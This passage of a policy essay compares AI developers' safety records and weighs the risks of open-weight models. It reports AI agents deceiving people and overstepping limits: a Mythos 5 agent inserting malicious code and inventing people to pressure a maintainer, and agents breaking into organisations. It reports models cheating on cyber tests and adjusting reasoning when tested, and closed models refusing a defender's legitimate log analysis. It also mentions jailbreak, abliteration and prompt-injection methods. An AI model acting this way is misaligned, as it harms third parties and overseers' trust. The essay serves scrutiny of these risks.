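| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

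In this table, Anthropic's model exceeded its instructions in 21% of its runs, against 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. Most of the actions that exceeded instructions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

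The exercise was also poorly suited to ranking developers. AISI had designed it to compare a new practice network with an old one. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the task as necessary for success. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It warned that it could not say how likely the behaviour was in other conditions.

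The other five models had no incidents across 44 runs, but this does not show that their developers are more careful, either. Their combined incident rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a weaker model may stay within its limits because it cannot find a way past them.

The test counts against the assumption that the company with the best reputation for safety will have the best-behaved model once the filters are off, but it does not show that OpenAI builds safer models than Anthropic. On the day AISI published its findings, a second outside tester reported incidents involving both companies' models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

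### Pledges and pauses

Restraint that costs a company money is better evidence of care than a statement of principle, since a careless company has little reason to pay for it. A promise of restraint made in advance is better still, because the company cannot easily reconsider when the cost arrives. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up such a promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new safety framework, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). With American developers as close together as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead for the commitment to apply.

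Both companies nevertheless paused some work after the summer's incidents. For two weeks, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were reacting to failures that had already happened. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, urging the companies to pause next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

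In September OpenAI went further and shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had presented the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as its best aligned yet. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the share of misaligned outcomes had fallen from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. A model that can recognise a test and adjust its explanations might be less safe in use than its score suggests.

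Anthropic announced its largest delay on 30 November, postponing the first stage of its next model's training (pretraining) from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

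Some reports confused this delay with two other decisions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had separately postponed the general release of some models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. He said it had also limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its controls. The limit on staff use may matter more, since the summer's attacks came from models in internal use.

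A six-week delay offsets only part of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the average for that year would fall to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing.

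Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have pushed up the price, and a company can lose its lead through a delay without its shares falling immediately. But the rise makes it harder to present the decision as a great financial sacrifice.

### Acceleration during the calls to slow down

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on 12 September, so at least one of those models was probably still in training when he called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before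 it made the training delay public. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after admitting the attack on Hugging Face.

This is not necessarily hypocrisy, since Amodei had asked for coordinated pacing. Releasing a model with strong safeguards may also be quite safe. But Anthropic's conduct is poor evidence for any claim that it would put caution first when its rivals did not.

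A safety framework can restrain a developer only if the developer notices and admits when it crosses a threshold, and there is some doubt about whether Anthropic does. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, on her reading of Anthropic's framework, the company had already passed the level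 it calls "dramatic acceleration".

In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its main safeguards, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, had not been running on its contractors' conversations with the models. The lapse lasted 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and affected about 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It deserves credit for publishing this, but it asks governments to treat biological weapons as one of four risks serious enough to block a model, and its own safeguard against that risk was off for most of a year.

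### Tests of rivals' models

The best-known government test of Chinese models supports the view that American developers have been more careful. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by CAISI, the US federal testing agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests. When the testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

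CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so it is not a neutral party in the contest between the two countries. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to check CAISI's choice of tests and competitors, but bias would not easily explain a gap between 94% and 8%. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other researchers can run their own tests.

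The test has two more serious limits as evidence for restriction. It is more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released new models. Like any test of current practice, it also cannot show whether DeepSeek would do better under a binding rule.

Tests of an open-weight model's original safeguards are also incomplete, because users can remove those safeguards. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, which are copies altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Many are available to download from Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told the magazine that abliteration does not make a model more capable, but lets it answer requests it would previously have refused. Anyone can alter an American open-weight model in the same way. A high refusal rate shows that the developer took care, but the safeguards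 give much less protection once the weights are public.

Some Chinese developers are also expanding their safety work. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up an alignment and preparedness team to study the risks of more capable systems. The new team is a sign that such companies can change, though it is not evidence that their models are safer. The effects of Chinese regulation that the Future of Life Institute found in its safety ratings are another sign that they can change.

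Smaller and open-weight developers have no comparable list of break-ins, but this is weak evidence in their favour. They may have run fewer hacking tests, searched their records less thoroughly or had models that could not carry out such attacks. If their models lacked the ability, that may not last long. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and Mozilla put the leading open-weight models just over four months behind the best closed American ones in a September report.

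### How far the record supports each claim

Anthropic's claim to develop AI more safely than its rivals is strongest against developers such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards failed a direct test and whose safety policies are thin or missing. The claim is weaker against OpenAI. In Anthropic's favor, OpenAI's break-in did more damage and followed warnings that OpenAI had failed to act on, while Anthropic has let outsiders examine more of its work and delayed a training run without an incident forcing it to. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in the British test, Anthropic overlooked its own break-ins for months, and OpenAI gave up the release of a new model. An impartial reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is more open about its failures than its main rivals, but the record does not establish that its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe.

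The record gives much weaker support to a company's claim to be the only safe developer. A company making that claim would have to explain why its own models had broken into three organisations, and why its rivals could not adopt the same remedies it had. OpenAI and Anthropic made broadly similar changes within weeks of each other. Anthropic also discovered its own failures because OpenAI's disclosure of a worse one prompted it to search. If Anthropic had been the only developer at the frontier, it might have taken much longer to discover the break-ins that began in April.

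## Do more outside researchers and developers make AI safer?

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its own break-ins only after a rival had disclosed a worse one. Both cases fit the view that AI is safer when many people can check it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July, states that view most fully. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and many other companies signed it.

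The signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. A closed model can still be stolen or misused, and it can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If society relies on a few such models, each failure does more damage. With open weights, a broad community can examine a model, find its flaws and build safeguards. The signatories add that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability.

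This argument requires only that outsiders find and fix enough problems to outweigh the added risk of open-weight models. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them. A developer's own staff may share the same assumptions and have reasons to prefer good news, so outsiders who need nobody's permission could well notice problems that the staff miss. But the signatories cite no study that measures this benefit and rely mainly on a comparison with open-source software.

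One event that month did support them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Closed developers could avoid this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for a small group, but a company under attack may not already have that approval.

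### Who signed, and what they gain

PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open-weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports an early count of 77 firms, and Microsoft put the number of signatories above 270 by 3 August. They include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the model developers Meta and Mistral, many software companies and investors, and nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, joined over the weekend after the letter appeared. That left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to have declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

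Signing the letter required little of Google and OpenAI, because it asks governments not to restrict open-weight models but does not ask anyone to publish one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that both companies stayed out of the alliance, which Nvidia launched three days later. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

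Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers if OpenAI and Anthropic build their own chips. Replit, which sells services based on other companies' models, told her it would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. She suggests that OpenAI may want to keep the government from deciding which models a company can offer. Anthropic has a financial interest in the opposite policy, since cheap open models could reduce what it can charge. Because companies on both sides have money at stake, their positions are poor evidence of which policy is safer.

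### Three kinds of openness

The safety argument for openness covers three different things, and each would have to work in its own way:

- **Downloadable weights.** Researchers can look inside a model, alter it and repeat an experiment on the same version for years. This improves safety if they discover why a model misbehaves, or how to prevent it, and developers use what they learn.
- **Research access to closed models.** Outsiders can test the product that people actually use, including its filters. This improves safety if they report the flaws they find and the developer fixes them.
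- **More independent developers.** Companies with different staff and methods may make different mistakes and expose one another's. This improves safety if their failures do not coincide and the lessons spread.

A government can encourage outside research, open weights or independent developers without encouraging the other two. For example, it could require closed developers to give outside researchers access without requiring anyone to publish weights. Publishing weights also does not necessarily produce independent developers, because companies that adapt the same open model share its flaws.

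### What researchers learn from weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. It identified eight ways researchers use models. Five require the weights. Without them, two more, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and examining a model's internals, are usually possible only in a very limited form. The eighth is prompting (giving a model inputs and studying its outputs), and researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else.

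About 27% of the papers that needed weights examined a model's internals, and some of those studies are directly relevant to safety. One team found that even minor edits to a particular layer of a model could make the model give unethical answers. Another used knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time.

These figures do not show how much safety research depends on open weights. Miller and colleagues excluded papers in which researchers only prompted open models, and they did not choose papers for their relevance to safety. Fine-tuning was the most common use, at 67%, and researchers often used it to make models better at subjects such as mathematics or chemistry. Open weights therefore help outsiders make models more capable as well as safer.

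*Modelpedia* (2026) is broader but rougher. It collects 1,026 findings about models, which a language model extracted from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Most findings were correlational, meaning that researchers measured and compared models without changing anything inside them. Experiments that change something inside a model to see its effect give much better evidence of what causes a behaviour, and researchers mostly ran these on open models.

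Access to a model's internals does not always make its flaws easier to find, however. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and not to disclose them. They gave an AI agent various tools for identifying the behaviours. The most successful tools used only prompts. Tools that read the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but made almost no difference in another. Outsiders may therefore be able to find many flaws in a closed model without its weights. But the researchers had to retrain models to set up the test, which is much easier with open models.

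Outsiders also seem able to do most safety research without the most capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* classified 6.5% of safety papers from 2023 as dependent on frontier models, and only 1.9% of those from 2025. This counts against Anthropic's founding argument that safety research requires building large models. But the share was 7.3% among the most-cited quarter of papers, and the low figures may partly reflect that researchers without access to frontier models cannot write papers that depend on them.

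A ban on open models would affect scientists in many fields. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) draws on 21 million articles and finds that 44.0% of the 2026 papers using a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Chinese open-weight models accounted for an estimated 9.2% of use even in papers with no visible link to China. These figures cover all of science, so they measure how much a ban would affect research in general but not how it would affect safety.

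The claim that a broad community will develop safeguards has less support. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems. It says there is little research on safety tools for open-weight models and warns that private companies have limited incentives to develop them. Developers of these models often do little suitable testing either. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to such models. It reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 and found that one family met all four, while most met none.

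In Anthropic's published reply to the letter, Amodei denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The evidence so far supports him on that narrow point. Open weights have helped researchers understand models, but that understanding has not yet produced many safeguards for open models.

### Testing closed models from outside

Outsiders have found serious flaws in closed models too. By March 2024 they had shown that users could get past safeguards by writing in languages for which models had little training data, and could remove safeguards through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list these and many other examples. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

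Yet the companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product reproduced other people's work. Longpre and colleagues drew their evidence about how such risks deter researchers from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues, so it doesn't show how often this happens and leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred.

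They asked companies to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. These rules typically require researchers to report a flaw promptly, avoid other people's private data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

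The protection would be worth little if the company alone decided who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did under their policies at the time. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so some research would need a change in the law or in prosecutors' policy. But companies can do a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also concludes that outside researchers will probably need protection from liability to study AI systems in use.

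A researcher who finds a flaw must also get the report to everyone who can fix it. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many researchers did not know that the relevant forms existed. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Sharing matters because one attack often works on several models, as the prompts devised with Llama's weights did.

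Their remedy is a single form, with six required fields, that people can use to send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Research access offers the clearest path from finding a flaw to fixing it of the three kinds of openness, because a closed developer can update the model for all its users at once. But the developer can also ignore researchers' reports, or withdraw an old version of a model so that other researchers can't repeat the experiment. Access to released products also would not have let researchers examine the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was using only internally.

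### Adding developers

There is much less evidence that adding developers improves safety. Anthropic's belated search of its records shows the value of a second frontier developer, but it doesn't show that a tenth would help. Competitors may also repeat one another's mistakes. Forlini reports that Britain's AI Security Institute says every model it has tested has tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. If developers with different staff and owners all produce models with this fault, another developer using similar methods probably will too.

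A new developer might not do much testing of its own. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to those for a similarly capable model released weeks earlier. Competition can still let customers leave a careless developer, but most customers cannot judge the risk of a catastrophe and would not suffer most of the harm from one.

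The best reason to want more developers is that they might try different approaches to safety. Finding flaws in existing models does not require more developers, because universities and independent evaluators can do it without building frontier models and adding to the race. The case for giving more researchers access to these models is therefore considerably stronger than the case for more developers.

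### Is an open model like open-source software?

Much of the internet runs on open-source software, and the signatories take its success as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The comparison helps in some ways, but model weights differ from source code in what people can learn by inspecting them, who has a reason to inspect them, and what happens after someone finds a flaw.

A trained person can read source code and sometimes find, understand and correct an error. But the code that runs a language model reveals little about whether the model will deceive a user or help to make a weapon, because the model acquired those behaviours in training. What the model learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by changing one part of it and seeing how its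 answers change. Such experiments can reveal causes that reading the code would not, but they cannot show that a model has no hidden faults.

Most open-weight models are also less open than open-source software. Miller and colleagues reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers publish the code as well as the weights, document the training data well enough, and allow free use and modification. None of the models they studied had public pretraining data, so outsiders could not check it for dangerous or malicious material.

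Publishing code or a model does not guarantee that anyone will examine it closely. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library used by much of the web, went unreported for about two years even though anyone could read the code. Examining a model also requires computing power. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' study were small enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Far fewer outsiders can afford to study the largest open models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

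Incentives also differ. A company that uses OpenSSL wants to find its flaws because they expose the company's own data. A company that uses an open model for customer service has a similar reason to look for flaws that could leak its customers' details, but little reason to check whether the model would help a stranger make a virus. Academics do some of this work. Nearly 90% of the papers that Miller and colleagues studied had academic authors, although that figure may overstate academics' share of the work because they are more likely than companies to publish.

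Open-source software and open-weight models differ most in what happens after someone finds a flaw. Neither kind of developer can force users to update, but most software users want to because the flaw puts them at risk. A weak safeguard in a model mainly endangers other people, and a malicious user will prefer the old version. The open-source comparison therefore works fairly well for flaws that harm a model's own users, but badly for flaws that help them harm others.

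Suppose 100 outside teams study an open model and 10 study a closed one, and each team independently has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, for the open model and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, for the closed one. If the closed developer always fixes a reported flaw for everyone, a given copy of the open model is more likely to be fixed only if the open model's fix reaches more than about 21% of the copies in use (0.18 ÷ 0.87). That may be easy when users want the fix, but if malicious users want to keep the flaw, the fix may reach almost none of their copies, however many researchers study the model.

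Outside testing of an open-weight model is most valuable before release, because a fix can still reach every copy. A developer could give independent researchers the weights under controlled conditions for a few months, fix the problems they find, and only then release the model. Researchers would get the deep access that developers of closed models rarely give, and the developer could still decide not to release the model.

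## Does releasing a model's weights help attackers more than defenders?

Testing an open-weight model before release is especially important because its developer permanently loses control of every copy after publishing the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can run the copies on private computers, where nobody can monitor them.

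Anyone with a model's weights can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

Attackers may not need to alter the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's previous version refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get past its safeguards. But it did not refuse in any of the ten tests that asked it to work step by step towards exploiting a known software flaw.

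People already try to use closed models for cyberattacks and biological attacks too, and AI companies can see this in their usage data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. A company that sees an attempt can block it and ban the user, but the developer of an open-weight model usually won't know about the attempt.

The case for limiting a model's release depends on how much harm that particular release would add, so none of this shows that every model should stay closed. Released weights can't be recalled, but neither can chemistry textbooks, and most textbooks do far more good than harm.

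### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines, books and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea into the debate and found that research at the time was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models have improved so much since then that this finding is now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison the paper called for is still the right one.

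In an invented example, criminals cause 100 serious break-ins a year with existing tools and would cause 120 if a model's weights were public. The release would add 20 break-ins, not 120. If defenders could use the same weights to prevent 30 break-ins, the release would reduce the total by 10. People who disagree about whether openness favours attackers or defenders disagree about which of these two effects is larger.

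The answer also depends on what is already public, because a release adds little if an equally capable open-weight model is available. A regulator who compares each new model only with the last one could therefore approve a long series of small increases in harm. Ten releases that each raised the annual harm by 10% would together raise it by about 160%. To avoid this, the regulator could also compare each model with a fixed starting point.

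### Cyberattacks

Open weights helped a defender when Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards on the closed models it tried first could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to an open model, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

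Hugging Face did not name the closed models in this account, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". So the claim that American closed models refused to help is broadly right, though they did not refuse everything.

Hugging Face also benefited from running the model on its own systems, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left them. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

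In this incident, open weights helped only the defender, because the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's own models. But criminals can use open weights too, and recent models would help them considerably. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is more worrying for small, poorly protected organisations than for well-defended ones.

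GLM-5.3 came even closer to the leading closed models on one test. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, succeeded in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a cheap open rival is dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security firm Irregular, which also supplies tests to Anthropic, tested the model on 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The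 two tests were not identical, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best closed models overall.

Some test scores may also exaggerate what a model can do against unfamiliar software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model succeeded partly by recalling code from its training. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

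Defenders have some natural advantages. They can search their own software before anyone attacks it, and a developer who finds a flaw can write one fix that works for every user. But an attacker needs to find only one flaw that someone has not fixed, so which side benefits more depends heavily on how quickly users install fixes.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, a closed model, similarly built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes.

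In an example with invented figures, an attacker needs 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and users install the fix after 40 days, so users are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, users are exposed for 39 days, even though they install the fix as quickly as before. To get back to 10 days of exposure, they would have to install it within 11 days.

At first, a much more capable open-weight model would probably help attackers target organisations that are slow to install updates, such as hospitals with old equipment. Over time, it might help defenders more, if software companies used it to find flaws before releasing their products. Tests of simulated attacks cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because they do not count the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model.

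Defenders also need a model that follows instructions. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to. Such a model poses little risk when it analyses a log, but it could cause new problems if a security team lets it act freely on its network.

### Biological attacks

Amodei argues that attackers would have a much greater advantage in biology. In Anthropic's July reply on open weights, he worries that sufficiently capable models could let people use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons. He writes that defence would take years "in the best case", and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccine development.

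A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs development, trials, manufacture and a separate injection for each person. AI might shorten development, but defenders would still have to do the rest. If missing knowledge holds attackers back, while clinical trials and manufacturing hold defenders back, giving both sides the same model helps attackers more.

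There is some evidence that models can supply the knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025 models outperformed PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. Help with these problems might be particularly valuable to someone without an experienced supervisor.

Open-weight models also seem more likely than American closed models to discuss dangerous biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could waste an attacker's time.

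Even with good advice, an attacker also needs practical skill, equipment and materials to succeed in the laboratory. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation compared teams that used chatbots and the internet to plan an attack with teams that used only the internet. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This is evidence that the models of the time didn't help substantially, but those models were much weaker than today's, and the teams only had to plan.

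These studies do not show how much a current model would help an inexperienced person make a biological weapon. Amodei does not claim to know, and he wants models tested before release to find out. He makes a strong argument that defence is slow, but his claim that attack is quick still needs evidence from people doing laboratory work with safe substitutes.

Developers can reasonably wait for that evidence before releasing their most capable models, because they can't take the weights back if a model turns out to make pandemics much easier to start. Delaying a harmless model means its users lose a few months of access. But this reasoning only applies to models that could plausibly pose such a danger. Otherwise, developers could justify withholding any model by describing a frightening enough scenario.

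### How long would a restriction last?

A restriction on one model's weights loses most of its value once another developer publishes an equally capable model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. Later estimates for GLM-5.3 differ, as the table shows. The last row comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI.

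| Source | Capability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

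The organisations used different tests, so the table does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's own measurements suggest that it has shrunk from the six to ten months AISI found for models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. It did not test biology, so its result can't be assumed to hold there.

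Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use once they catch up with closed ones. On AISI's simulated network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with an open-weight model.

With a lag this short, a restriction mostly delays attackers. If an American developer kept its best weights private, a Chinese developer would probably publish a comparable model within months. A restriction on American open-weight models that were no better than GLM-5.3 might not delay attackers at all, because they could download GLM-5.3 instead.

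AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards. Several months is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, but it is much less useful against a biological threat if the defence takes years. If a vaccine took three years to develop and distribute, a six-month delay would cover only a sixth of that time.

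Briefly delaying a release therefore helps least where the release might do the most damage. Lasting protection against biological misuse would require either a limit that nearly every capable developer followed, including those in China, or a way to publish models that lack the dangerous ability.

### Can developers make open weights safer?

Researchers have made progress on publishing models that lack dangerous knowledge. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in the weights, where someone can recover it. Removing dangerous material from the training data should work better, because the model never learns it.

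*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the University of Oxford, AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers filtered out text related to biological threats, trained the models from scratch, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

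Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in a summary by the University of Oxford (2025) that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is a little too strong, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering would be most useful against someone who doesn't know what to look for, and less useful against someone who already has the right documents.

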